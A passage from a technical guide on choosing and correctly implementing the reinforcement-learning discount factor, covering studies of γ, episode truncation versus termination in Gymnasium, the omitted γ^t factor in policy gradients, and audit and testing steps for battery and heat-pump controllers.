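Zhang and colleagues also studied a designer who wants to maximise a discounted return. In theory, the actor's update at step t then needs a factor of γ^t, but most implementations leave it out. On two robots with six discount factors each, leaving it out gave a higher discounted return than including it in 8 of 12 cases.

Late steps could have helped either by improving the policy directly or by training the network's shared layers. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward once γ^t had fallen below 0.05, which takes about 300 steps at γ = 0.99. Late rewards then had little effect on the discounted score but trained the actor towards the opposite behaviour. The version with the factor now did much better than the usual one in 10 of 12 cases.

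They also built a version in which late steps trained the shared layers through a separate output, without directly changing the policy. With the original rewards, it improved on the correct version in all eight cases where the usual version had been better. With reversed rewards, it did about as well as the correct version. The late data had therefore helped mainly by improving the network's representation.

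### Shorter horizons when information is missing

A controller that cannot observe the full state may gain little from a long horizon. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) bounds the loss from planning with too low a discount factor and an inaccurate model. The bound is smaller if all states have similar values, or if actions have little influence on the next state. If actions have no influence on the next state, a controller with γ = 0 loses nothing.

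Actions appear to have less influence when part of the state is hidden. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, then merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The critical discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations decreased, and with a single observation γ = 0 was enough. These calculations treat the latest observation as if it were the whole state, so they apply to controllers without memory.

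They also trained PPO on CartPole, where a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. They trained ten controllers for each combination of five discount factors (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.98) and three levels of sensor noise, and tested each controller on 100 new episodes. With accurate sensors, a discount factor of 0.98 gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with strong noise the controllers learned nothing useful at any discount factor.

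The experiment included no discount factor between 0.73 and 0.98 (effective horizons of about 4 and 50 steps), so we can't tell from it which value is best. A designer could also try to restore the missing information. If a battery controller lacks a weather forecast, adding the forecast to the state addresses the cause of the problem, while lowering γ only limits its effects.

### When a high discount factor works better

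*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found the opposite of the robot experiments. Its controller sets the population size of a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of n bits. The reward at each step is the improvement in the best solution minus the number of candidates evaluated. A good hand-derived policy takes about 67 steps for n = 50 and 150 for n = 100, so an effective horizon of 100 steps is enough for n = 50 but not for n = 100.

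The study compared PPO with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which learns a value for each action and normally chooses the action with the highest value. The table gives the running time of the best policy from each setting, divided by n, for n = 300. Lower is better.

| γ | DDQN, plain reward | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
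| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

The hand-derived policy scores 6.30 and the best known policy 5.75. With the plain reward, DDQN beat the hand-derived policy only at the two highest discount factors. Learning was still fairly unstable at these values, but the table lists the best policy found during training. A designer who saves and tests intermediate policies can therefore benefit from a high γ even if training later deteriorates.

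The shifted reward subtracts a constant at every step to encourage exploration. It worked best at γ = 0.99, where learning was steadier than with the plain reward at γ = 1. The study's explanation is that the shift changes the values by up to the constant divided by 1 − γ, which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Another likely reason is that episodes vary in length. Without a discount, the constant becomes a penalty on the number of steps, so the learner may prefer a search with fewer steps even if it evaluates more candidates in total.

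PPO did badly with the plain reward at every γ. The variance of its returns stayed around 20 for all episode lengths at γ = 0.99, but rose exponentially with episode length at γ = 1. An automatic search over 43 combinations of settings chose γ = 0.986 and made learning steadier, but did not find better policies for the larger problems. PPO's main obstacle here was something other than the discount, and trying different values of γ would not have identified it.

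### Letting the discount vary

Wang and colleagues train a small network to choose a discount factor γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Adjusting γ to reduce the critic's bootstrapping error fails because a lower γ reduces the error without improving the estimates. In their test, this method gave a γ of about 0.91 in every state.

AdaGamma instead compares the one-step estimate r + γ(s)V(s′) with a five-step return calculated with a separate reference discount. The network adjusts γ(s) to reduce the difference between the two, so just lowering γ(s) no longer helps. In the same test, the learned discounts averaged 0.97 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

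The table gives rewards averaged over five runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm that also rewards the actor for varying its actions. The fixed discount factor is 0.99.

| Task | SAC, fixed | SAC, learned | PPO, fixed | PPO, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,371 | 6,908 | 412 | 477 |
| Ant | 3,101 | 4,130 | 990 | 1,172 |
| SafetyPointGoal1 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |

Wang and colleagues also ran the algorithms with γ fixed at the average learned value, which did worse than the state-dependent version. Some differences are uncertain because there were only five runs. For SAC on Ant, the standard deviation was 748 with a fixed discount and 1,155 with a learned one.

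They then tested the method on JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery platform, where a controller chose coupons for about a million users. Half the users received coupons from ordinary SAC and half from the version with learned discount factors. Over four weeks, the learned discount factors led to more orders per user, while coupon spending as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1% between the two groups.

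Samiei and colleagues combine several horizons instead. They train ten critics, with effective horizons from 2 to 512 steps and one without a discount, and a separate function decides how much weight each critic receives in each state. An undiscounted bootstrapping error trains these weights. They first measured which fixed horizons worked best in three grid tasks:

| Task | Maximum episode length | Best effective horizon |
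|---|---|---|
| Collect 40 scattered items | 5,000 steps | 16–32 steps |
| Reach a goal and avoid lava | 2,500 steps | 32–512 steps |
| Reach a large reward in time, then collect small ones | 6,250 steps | 128 steps |

The best horizons were far shorter than the episodes. In the collection task, they were longer when the items were fewer or more widely scattered, so the distance to the next useful reward was a better guide to the best horizon than the length of the episode. The short horizons may also reflect missing information, because the state included only the agent's position and orientation, not which items it had already collected.

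When the task changed every 4,000 episodes, the combined critics earned 36 to 40 of 40 possible points in all ten runs. In the third task, they always reached the large reward but did not reliably collect the small ones. In half the runs, they gave most weight to unsuitable horizons. These critics were tables, so the experiment does not test the problems Zhang and colleagues found in neural networks.

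### Keeping the undiscounted goal with a short horizon

Tessler and Mannor's method, reward tweaking, keeps a low γ but changes the reward. In their smallest example, going left earns 0.5 twice, while going right earns 0 and then 2. With γ = 0.2, the discounted totals are 0.6 and 0.4, so the learner goes left. Dividing the second reward on each side by 0.2 makes the discounted totals 1 and 2, the same as the undiscounted sums.

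Dividing every reward by γ^t would recover the undiscounted sum in any task of known length, but it would restore the noise the discount was meant to remove. At γ = 0.99, it would multiply the last reward of a 1,000-step episode by about 23,000. Tessler and Mannor instead learn a replacement reward from pairs of recorded trajectory segments. They adjust this reward until the segment with the higher undiscounted total also has the higher discounted total. On Hopper, the learned reward improved the undiscounted score at all tested discount factors up to 0.99, but did not eliminate the instability above 0.99.

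Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, leave the reward unchanged and correct the critic's estimate. They start from the observation that simply raising γ to 1 − 1/T, or 0.999 for a 1,000-step task, rarely works well in practice. Their method learns values with a low γ and uses them to approximate the values for a higher γ′. A reward t steps away should have the weight

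$$(\gamma')^t = \big(\gamma + (\gamma'-\gamma)\big)^t = \gamma^t + t\,\gamma^{t-1}(\gamma'-\gamma) + \cdots$$

The ordinary critic supplies the first term, γ^t. For the next term, the method treats the critic's values at later states as rewards, multiplies them by γ′ − γ, and sums them with discount γ. Repeating this gives further terms. The table shows how quickly the weight of the last step in a 96-step day recovers as terms are added, with γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 1.

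| Corrections added | Weight of the last step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 98% |

Each correction also adds noise. Tang and colleagues tested the expansion on a random ten-state problem with γ = 0.2 and γ′ = 0.8. With exact calculations, the error fell exponentially as they added terms. With ten sampled trajectories, it fell at first and later rose slightly. Fewer terms worked better when the value estimates were noisier.

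Fixed-horizon learning also avoids a discount. It bootstraps each value only from the value for a shorter horizon, so an error cannot feed back into the estimate it came from. The network needs one output for every horizon, which is manageable for 96 steps. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a horizon that covered the whole episode performed much like ordinary bootstrapping with γ = 1, so the practical benefit comes from choosing a shorter one. For the Portuguese battery at 07:45, a horizon of 57 steps is long enough to include the whole evening peak at full weight.

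### Choosing γ for a 96-step day

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, set the discount factor from the episode length with a rule they credit to Hansen and colleagues:

$$\gamma = \frac{T/5-1}{T/5}, \quad\text{limited to the range from 0.95 to 0.995.}$$

The rule sets the effective horizon to a fifth of the episode length but keeps the discount between 0.95 and 0.995. Tasks of up to 100 steps therefore all get 0.95, and tasks of 1,000 steps or more all get 0.995. Palenicek and colleagues used the rule for robot arms and hands that receive a reward only for completing a task. In such tasks, a discount mainly encourages the robot to finish quickly.

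For 96 steps, the formula gives 0.948, which the lower limit raises to 0.95. The next table compares this rule with others on the Portuguese tariff. Its last column shows how much the bill would rise if the controller maximised the discounted total exactly, assuming the same steady 20 kW demand as before.

| Rule | γ | Weight of the last step | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped formula | 0.95 | 0.8% | About €3 |
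| 1 − 1/T | 0.9896 | 37% | About €0.89 |
| Common default | 0.99 | 38% | About €0.89 |
| Last step keeps 90% of its weight | 0.9989 | 90% | At most €0.04 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 100% | None |

The clipped formula does worst because its effective horizon is only five hours. A better starting point is to derive γ from the tariff. The controller will buy the evening's energy at the night price, rather than 40 steps later at the standard price, only if 0.10 × γ⁴⁰ exceeds 0.09, so γ has to be above 0.9974.

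A designer can then choose the training discount in these steps:

1. Set aside some days for testing, and score every controller on its undiscounted bill for those days, including the value of the energy left at midnight.
2. Include the time of day in the state. For an episode that does not start at a fixed hour, include the number of steps remaining as well.
3. Train with γ = 0.99, 0.995, 0.9975, 0.999 and 1. The effective horizons are 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 steps, and then unlimited.
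4. Repeat each setting with at least five random seeds and adjust the learning rate each time, because γ changes the size of the values and of the updates.
5. Choose the setting with the lowest average bill. If two settings differ by less than the variation between runs, prefer the higher γ, since more data can reduce its variance but cannot remove the bias of the lower one.

Testing γ = 1 is worthwhile even if 0.999 does worse than 0.9975, because performance can fall and then rise again as γ increases. If the agent learns badly at every setting above 0.9974, the designer can keep a lower γ and try a fixed-horizon critic or a Taylor correction.

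The plan assumes that training episodes end after 96 steps, unlike the year-long simulation that Hussain and colleagues used. With independent noise, an undiscounted return is about eight times as noisy as one with γ = 0.999 over a year, but only 5% noisier over a day. Splitting the year into days, each with a terminal value, therefore removes most of the reason for a training discount.

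## Making the training code optimise the chosen objective

Splitting a year of battery operation into one-day episodes creates a last step at every midnight, and the designer has to specify what follows it. If the designer gets this wrong, the controller optimises something other than the bill, even if the reward and γ are correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the treatment of episode endings the most consequential implementation detail.

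### True endings and convenient cuts

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished tasks that really end at a time limit from tasks that a designer interrupts. In a 300-step contest, nothing after the last step counts. But a walking robot should keep walking indefinitely, and the designer stops the simulation only to restart it from a different position.

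If the limit belongs to the task, the state after the last step has a value of zero, and the observation must include the number of steps remaining. If the designer only interrupts the task, the state at the cut still has a future, and the learner has to bootstrap from the critic's estimate of it. The target for updating the critic is therefore

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending,}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut.}\end{cases}$$

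### One battery update by hand

Suppose the Portuguese battery holds 10 kWh at 23:45, the building draws 20 kW, and the episode stops at midnight. If the controller discharges the battery, it delivers 9.5 kWh after losses. The building uses 5 kWh, which saves €0.45, and exports the rest for €0.25. If the controller holds the energy, it saves nothing now, but the 10 kWh still stored at midnight is worth €0.95. To keep the numbers small in the table, γ is 1, rewards are savings compared with an idle battery, and values are relative to an empty battery.

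| Meaning of midnight | Target for releasing | Target for holding |
|---|---|---|
| True ending, leftover energy worthless | €0.70 | €0 |
| Cut, with bootstrapping | €0.70 + €0 | €0 + €0.95 |

Suppose the critic currently values the 23:45 state at €0.80, the controller holds the energy, and the step size is 0.1. If the code treats midnight as a true ending, the estimate falls to 0.80 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.80) = €0.72. If it treats midnight as a cut, the estimate rises to 0.80 + 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.80) = €0.815. Repeated updates towards zero teach the controller to empty the battery before midnight.

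Bootstrapping at midnight causes a different problem when the goal is to minimise an undiscounted bill. An ordinary critic estimates total future cost rather than value relative to an empty battery, so with γ = 1 its estimates never converge. The designer can avoid this by making midnight a terminal state and adding the terminal value to the last reward. The target for holding is then €0.95 without bootstrapping, and γ can stay at 1. But if the code adds the terminal value and also bootstraps, it may count the leftover energy twice, giving a target of about €1.90.

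*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) handles truncated episodes without bootstrapping by running each episode past its nominal limit until the remaining discounted rewards can total no more than a chosen tolerance. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this takes 459 extra steps. The number of extra steps grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the method does not suit an undiscounted sum.

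### What the 2018 experiments found

Pardo and colleagues used a task called Last Moment to show why an agent needs to know the remaining time. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. In a 96-step episode, jumping at the last step gives a total of 1, and jumping at the first step gives a total of −94. An agent that does not know the time cannot tell the first step from the last, so its best policy is never to jump.

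They then trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each and a limit of 1,000 steps for all but one task. Adding the remaining time to the observation significantly improved performance and stability. With γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO often matched the time-aware version at first and then stopped improving. Better policies reach the time limit more often, and states that look the same to ordinary PPO then give different returns. These differences are larger with γ = 1, where ordinary PPO often diverged. A designer who tests γ = 1 without the remaining time as an input may therefore wrongly conclude that the discount factor caused the failure.

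On Hopper, with 300-step episodes, the agent given the time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is correct for a 300-step episode, but the robot would fall if the episode continued.

For tasks without a natural end, Pardo and colleagues left the time out of the observation and bootstrapped wherever the time limit cut an episode off. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. PPO with this bootstrapping did far better than ordinary PPO.

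Bootstrapping at the cuts also helped a learner that stores and reuses past steps. Earlier researchers had found that a large store made learning much worse in a small grid. With this correction, the size of the store made almost no difference.

### How current libraries mark the end of an episode

Gymnasium, a widely used interface between simulators and learning algorithms, succeeded a library called Gym, whose older versions returned a single signal, `done`, for every kind of episode ending. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the four top search results for a deep Q-learning tutorial in July 2022 handled time limits correctly.

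Since version 0.26, the interface has returned two signals: `terminated` for a true ending and `truncated` for a cut. The correct target is

$$r + \gamma\,(1 - \texttt{terminated})\,V(s').$$

This change does not protect a designer who chooses the wrong signal. According to Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a time limit that belongs to the task counts as termination, and the observation must include the remaining time. But Gymnasium's standard TimeLimit wrapper always issues `truncated` when the limit is reached, as Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* shows. A designer who uses this wrapper to limit a battery day to 96 steps therefore marks midnight as a truncation. To mark it as a true ending, the simulator itself has to return `terminated` at the last step.

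This mistake can be hard to notice if the observation includes the number of steps remaining. No action follows the state with zero steps left, so the learner never updates that state's value. In a table initialised to zero, the value stays at zero and causes no error. A neural network extrapolates it from states with one step left, whose values already include the payment for leftover energy.

Software that collects data in batches must also handle episodes that continue from one batch into the next. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast GPU routines, distinguishes this case from true endings and cuts. After a cut, the next state in the stored data belongs to a new episode, so the learner has to bootstrap from the last state of the old episode, which the code must save before the simulator resets.

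These errors rarely stop a program, so they need a deliberate test. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking that the target at every true ending equals the immediate reward. It also warns of time-index errors, such as pairing a reward with the wrong action.

A test on a tiny task can find both. *PPO bug*, a thread on the Ray software project's user forum, describes a task in which state A leads to state B, and B leads to a reward of 1 and the end of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the correct values are 1 for B and 0.99 for A. With one-step targets, the user's critic valued B at 0.95 and A at 0. The code had set the termination signal one step too early, so the target for A left out the value of B.

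### The outer discount in the actor's update

The actor's update contains a discount that most code leaves out. Policy-gradient methods, which include most actor-critic learners, move the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For a discounted return, this direction is

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t,a_t)\, Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \psi(s,a) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

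Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ψ is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely. Q_γ(s, a) is the return expected after taking the action, with later rewards discounted relative to step t. The outer factor γ^t discounts step t relative to the start of the episode.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight implementations omitted the outer factor, but only one of the corresponding papers noted the omission. Two of the papers wrongly presented the expression without the factor as the gradient of the discounted return.

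Leaving out γ^t helps the actor learn from late steps. With γ = 0.99, the factor would reduce the thousandth step of an episode to 0.004% of its weight, so the actor would learn almost nothing from it. Zhang and colleagues found that late steps can be useful for training even when the goal is discounted. In *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023) proposed a learned correction that is less noisy than γ^t but requires training an additional model.

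### Why the shortened update need not follow any objective

Nota and Thomas proved that, in general, the update without γ^t is not the gradient of any objective. The following account uses the version of their paper corrected in October 2026.

Their proof uses a task with two decisions. In state 1, action a₁ leads to state 2 and action a₂ ends the episode, and neither earns a reward. In state 2, a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₂ earns nothing, and both end the episode. The policy chooses a₁ with probability p₁ = σ(θ₁) in state 1 and p₂ = σ(θ₂) in state 2, where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1.

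1. In state 1, a₁ leads to an expected reward of p₂ one step later, so its discounted value is γp₂. The update for the first parameter is F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂).
2. The agent reaches state 2 with probability p₁, and a₁ earns its reward there immediately. Without the outer factor, the update for the second parameter is F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).
3. If F₁ and F₂ were the two slopes of a single function, the derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁. This follows from the standard theorem that the order of differentiation does not matter for smooth functions.
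4. The two derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). Since σ′ is always positive, they are equal only if γ = 1.

The outer factor corrects this by multiplying F₂ by γ, because state 2 comes at step t = 1. The derivatives then match, and the update is the gradient of the discounted return, γp₁p₂.

To see what the mismatch means, suppose that the update does measure the slope of some score. The score would then have to return to its starting value whenever the policy does. With γ = 0.9, the policy can go round a loop in four moves:

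| Change in the policy | Change in the supposed score |
|---|---|
| Raise p₁ from 0.2 to 0.8, with p₂ at 0.2 | +0.108 |
| Raise p₂ from 0.2 to 0.8, with p₁ at 0.8 | +0.480 |
| Lower p₁ to 0.2, with p₂ at 0.8 | −0.432 |
| Lower p₂ to 0.2, with p₁ at 0.2 | −0.120 |

The policy is back where it began, but the changes add up to +0.036. No score can give the same policy two different values.

### When the update finds the worst policy

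An update can work well without being a gradient. In the two-decision task, the update raises both probabilities for any γ above 0, so it leads to the best policy. Nota and Thomas therefore built a second example in which the update fails. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing a₁ in every state, and γ is 0.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
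| Always a₁ | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always a₂ | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

With γ = 0, the actor's update uses only immediate rewards. At the first step a₁ is better by 2, and at the second a₂ is better by 4. Every episode passes through both steps, so the combined update is 2p(1−p) − 4p(1−p) = −2p(1−p), which always lowers p. The policy approaches always choosing a₂, which gives the lowest possible return under both criteria, −1 discounted and −99 undiscounted. With the outer factor, only the first step would count, and the policy would approach the best return under both.

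Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and note that the same failure can occur in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher. The corrected version limits the result to the exact average update over whole episodes of the current policy. The result does not automatically carry over to PPO, which makes several updates on a fixed batch of data, or to soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and rewards random actions.

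The failure depends on the shared parameter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that if each state has its own parameters, exact updates without γ^t still reach the highest discounted return. Their proof assumes that an episode can start in any state, and that every policy either finishes the task eventually or keeps visiting all states. For policies with shared parameters, they proved that the difference between the update directions with and without γ^t shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, after adjusting for overall size. When they trained neural networks on three small tasks, the two versions generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1, and at lower values the version without γ^t sometimes learned faster.

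### With an undiscounted goal, the bias is in the critic

If the designer wants to maximise the undiscounted sum, the factor γ^t equals 1 at every step, so omitting it changes nothing. The bias then comes from training the critic with γ below 1, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the two-decision task, a critic with γ = 0.9 makes the update for the first decision 10% too small and leaves the update for the second correct.

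Restoring the γ^t factor from the discounted formula is usually a mistake when the goal is undiscounted, because the code then maximises the discounted return.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how large the critic's bias can be. He started from an identity that expresses the undiscounted return through discounted values:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[V_\gamma(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} V_\gamma(s_t)\Big].$$

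For two steps with a reward of 1 each and γ = 0.9, the right side is 1.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 2, which equals the undiscounted sum. The usual actor update accounts for how the policy changes the values V_γ, but not for how it changes which states the agent visits. The missing part contains the factor 1 − γ, so the error is at most 1 − γ times a constant that depends on the task and can be large for long episodes.

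Nota also proved that the error disappears if γ rises towards 1 as the actor's step size falls during training, with 1 − γ shrinking at least as fast as the step size. With exact updates, training then converges to a point where no small change in the policy gives a first-order improvement in the undiscounted return. A designer could try this by lowering the learning rate and 1 − γ together, although the proof does not cover the noise and approximation errors of a neural-network critic.

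Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in fixed-length tasks with an undiscounted goal, an extra discount in the actor can reduce the bias and improve convergence in the long run. This seems to favour the outer factor, but they assumed that every policy eventually visits all states without a fixed period. A battery whose state includes the time of day breaks this assumption, because it can return to the same state only after a whole number of days.

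Their analysis covers tasks with a known last step. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that two policy-gradient methods converge for undiscounted tasks without a fixed length when the policy is stored as a table.

### Other settings that change the objective

Some interfaces return a discount factor at each step instead of an end signal. Google's TF-Agents library works this way, according to the Farama Foundation. If the simulator returns 0.99 and the learner multiplies that by its own discount factor of 0.99, the combined factor is 0.9801 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50. For an undiscounted task, the simulator should return 1 at ordinary steps and 0 at a true ending.

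**The control interval.** A designer who switches from 15-minute to 5-minute steps has to convert γ, as explained earlier, and raise a 96-step time limit to 288, because 96 of the shorter steps cover only eight hours. The λ of generalised advantage estimation, which many PPO implementations use, also applies per step. This method adds up the critic's one-step errors, weighting an error k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. Even with γ = 1, setting λ = 0.95 makes the actor rely mainly on the critic for rewards more than about 20 steps away, which causes no bias if the critic is accurate. Zhang and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because its effect resembles that of γ.

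Many programs use **reward normalisation**, which divides rewards by a running estimate of how much the discounted return varies. Gymnasium's version has its own γ, which is 0.99 by default according to Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers* and does not change with the learner's γ. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number does not affect which policy is best, but the estimate changes during training, so a euro in one week of data can count for more or less than a euro in another.

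Setting the normaliser's γ to 1 can be unsafe. The documentation of lagom, another reinforcement learning library, warns against it because the running total does not reset between episodes and would grow without limit. That normaliser also clips rewards to the range −10 to 10 by default. If the scale is €1, a €50 penalty for a bus that is not fully charged counts as only €10. Subtracting the average reward is equivalent to adding a constant to every reward, so it is safe only if all episodes have the same length.

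**Entropy bonuses.** In soft actor-critic, the bonus for random actions is part of the return, so it accumulates over the episode. Suppose a bus charger chooses between two power levels at each of 96 steps, with a bonus coefficient of 0.02. Choosing at random gives a total bonus of 0.02 × ln 2 × 96 = 1.33, which is more than a reward of 1 for a fully charged bus. The learner may therefore keep acting at random even if the bus is often not full. If the episode length can vary, a positive bonus also encourages the learner to prolong the episode. PPO usually applies its entropy bonus directly to the actor's update rather than to the return, so the bonus still favours randomness but does not accumulate over the episode.

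### Audit list

1. Add up the raw rewards for one logged day and compare the total with that day's bill, including any terminal value.
2. Check the signal at the last step. A day with its own terminal value should end with `terminated`, and a cut should end with `truncated`.
3. For a true time limit, check that the observation includes the steps remaining.
4. Train the critic on the A-to-B task with γ = 1. Both values should approach 1.
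5. At a cut, check that the learner bootstraps from the last state before the reset.
6. Search the simulator, the wrappers and the learner for every discount, and calculate their combined effect on one step.
7. If the goal is an undiscounted sum, leave γ^t out of the actor's update.
8. After changing the control interval, recalculate γ, λ and the time limit.
9. Score the finished controller on raw rewards, without normalisation, clipping or entropy bonuses.

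## Testing whether the discount is what limits a controller

A controller can perform badly even if its code correctly optimises the chosen objective. The discount factor γ may be so low that the controller ignores later savings, or so high that it learns badly, or the cause may be unrelated to γ. To find out which, a designer can measure how much money the controller loses, calculate how much of that loss the discount could explain, and then change only γ.

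### Scoring against fair references

The score should be the undiscounted bill for a set of test days, adjusted for any change in stored energy:

$$\text{score} = \text{bill} - v\,(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}}),$$

where v is the value of a stored kilowatt-hour. If the Portuguese battery starts the test with 100 kWh and ends it empty, the raw bill is €9.47 too low. Some studies leave this out. The settings of *RL-PaO* (2026), a study of battery scheduling, include no value for energy left at the end. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) avoids the problem because its battery starts and ends the day empty.

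The same study shows how much the choice of baseline affects the calculated saving. Its learned controller cost $180.19 for the day, 5.9% less than having no battery. Compared with a simple charging rule, the saving would be 17%, but only because that rule cost more than having no battery.

A designer needs at least three references: the cost with no battery, the cost with a simple MPC, and the cost with perfect foresight. Perfect foresight means an exact optimisation that knows all prices and demand in advance, so no real controller can do better. The controller's share of the possible saving is then

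$$\frac{C_{\text{none}} - C}{C_{\text{none}} - C_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

The share of the perfect-foresight profit that a controller captures is comparable only between controllers of the same system. In *GPU-Accelerated Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025), controllers captured a larger share when the storage took longer to discharge.

The MPC must minimise the true cost too. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, tested two versions of an MPC on a simulated battery in New York during the low prices of spring 2020. The version that planned with a wear cost of $10 per MWh earned $22.94 per two weeks, while the version that planned with prices alone lost $685.51. An MPC with the right cost can still be a weak reference. Prat and colleagues found large losses from one-day plans, and Bhattacharjee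 raised an MPC's profit by giving distant forecasts less weight.

### Separating the discount from the learning

The designer can then solve some past days exactly, once with γ = 1 and once with the training discount, and compare the undiscounted bills. The difference is the loss caused by the discount alone. For the Portuguese battery with a steady 20 kW demand, it is about €3 a day at γ = 0.95 and at most €0.04 at γ = 0.999. If a controller trained with γ = 0.999 loses €20 a day, a longer horizon will recover almost none of it.

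Discounted totals are not useful for this comparison. *Stochastic Optimal Control Problems for the Cost-Optimal Management of a Standalone Microgrid* (2025) calculates optimal decisions over a week for several discount rates. Raising the rate from 0 to 3% per hour lowers the expected cost from the worst starting state from 55.7 to 21.4. But at every rate tested, 86–93% of the best first actions match those at 3%, so the total falls mostly because later costs count for less.

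Next, the designer trains the controller with the current γ, a higher one and a lower one. Each γ is run with several random seeds, and the data, reward, network and other settings stay fixed. If the bill changes with γ, the designer should repeat the comparison with the learning rate adjusted for each γ.

The difference between settings has to be large compared with the variation between seeds. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a PPO controller earned $4.90 less per two weeks than the better MPC, but the standard deviation across its five seeds was $10.33. The standard error of its average was therefore about $4.60, nearly as large as the gap.

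An automatic search over many settings does not replace this test. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. Their search included discount factors (γ) of 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999, which at 15-minute steps give effective horizons of 8.3 to 250 hours. They scored each trial on an undiscounted sum of energy use and weighted discomfort, and reported final results on separate test periods. For one algorithm, the selected γ ranged from 0.97 to 0.999, depending on the weight given to comfort. The search changed the learning rate, batch size and other settings at the same time, so it does not show how much γ mattered.

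### Signs of a horizon that is too short or too long

A controller with too short a horizon does not prepare for later events. On the Portuguese tariff, the battery may still be empty at 08:00, when the cheapest hours end. An empty battery at 02:00 is not evidence of a short horizon, because the price stays the same all night. A heating controller may not start warming the building until people arrive.

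Missing information can produce the same behaviour. In the Brussels house, a conventional controller accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours of discomfort per two-week test, where one kelvin-hour means one degree outside the comfort limits for an hour. Almost half of this, 29.3 kelvin-hours, fell within two hours after the limits changed. The controller has no discount factor, and it failed to pre-heat because it had no forecast of the limits.

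A more specific check is to increase the delay between the cheap period and the peak until the controller stops charging. With the Portuguese night and peak prices, the storage rule predicts that the longest delay at which it still charges is 13 steps at γ = 0.95 and 69 steps at γ = 0.99. If the observed limit changes with γ in roughly this way, the discount is the cause. The training days must include a range of delays, because otherwise the controller may fail only because the tariff is unfamiliar.

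Too long a horizon can cause performance to collapse during training or to vary widely between seeds, but so can too little data. In *Counter-Dyna*, Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) trained heat-pump controllers with 30 seeds per experiment and γ = 0.95 throughout. Ordinary PPO gave volatile results. The results varied much less when they added 20 simulated steps for every real one, using a model of the building learned during training. Five weeks of real data were then enough to outperform ordinary training on 50 weeks. Lowering γ might also have reduced the variation, but the simulated steps did so without changing γ.

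The results of the exact calculation and the training runs together suggest what to change:

| Exact solution with the training γ | Training runs | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loses much of the possible saving | Bill falls as γ rises | A higher γ |
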